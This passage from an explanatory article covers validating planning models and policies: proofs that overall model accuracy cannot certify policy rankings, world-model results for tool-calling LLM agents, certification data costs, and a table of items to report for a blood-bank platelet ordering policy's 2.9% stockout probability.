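Zhu and colleagues prove that a model's general accuracy can't replace this test. An arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied options, and a model with entirely wrong transitions can still give every policy its correct value. They also prove that a record of failures may not show what to fix. If a robot takes a slow route, the trip's log looks the same whether the model misjudged a faster route or the planner would have missed it even with a perfect model. Telling these causes apart requires trying the other routes.

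In tests where language models had to call software tools correctly, agents that always followed the world model did worse than agents that ignored it. With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, average success on three benchmarks was 63% without the world model, 51% when the agent always followed it, and 92% under the rule.

Certification can require a lot of data. For the three-state shop over three steps, the general formula needs about 87,000 observations of each action in each state to certify that ordering beats waiting, even if the model is perfect. Testing both policies directly would take about 140 runs of each. The certificate covers any number of later comparisons, so it is worth the extra data only for an agent that makes many of them.

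### What to report with the number

A published probability should come with enough information for a reader to see which premises are supported by evidence. The entries for the platelet policy would be as follows.

| Item | Entry for the platelet policy |
|---|---|
| Result | 0.029, computed with Storm 1.7.0 on a chain of 5,209 states |
| Model source | Gross's MDP, with the weekly demand pattern of one Dutch regional blood bank from a 2007 study; Poisson demand in units of four pools, at most 20 units a day |
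| Horizon | 200 steps, which is 100 days |
| Start state | The model's initial state; the paper's description of the model gives no opening stock |
| Failure definition | Total stock of zero at the start of a step; a day on which demand exceeds stock doesn't count if an order is on its way |
| Policy version | A network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, always taking its top-ranked order; an order that doesn't fit becomes no order; the paper identifies no weights file |
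| Sensitivity | None reported for other demand rates or a different variance |
| Validation | None reported against a blood bank's records |
| Conditions of use | Demand as in the model, delivery every next morning, oldest stock issued first, correct stock counts, and staff who place the network's order unchanged |
| Expiry | Any change to the network or its software, or weekly demand that departs from 144 pools |

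Four of the entries record something missing, and a bank could supply most of it with little effort. It can look up the opening stock and the weights, and rerunning the check with other demand rates takes little computation. Validation takes longer, since even a first test of total demand needs weeks or months of records.

An abstract can state the result and its main caveat in one sentence: "In a model of a Dutch blood bank that we have not tested against the bank's records, the policy leaves the shelf empty at least once in 100 days with probability 2.9%."
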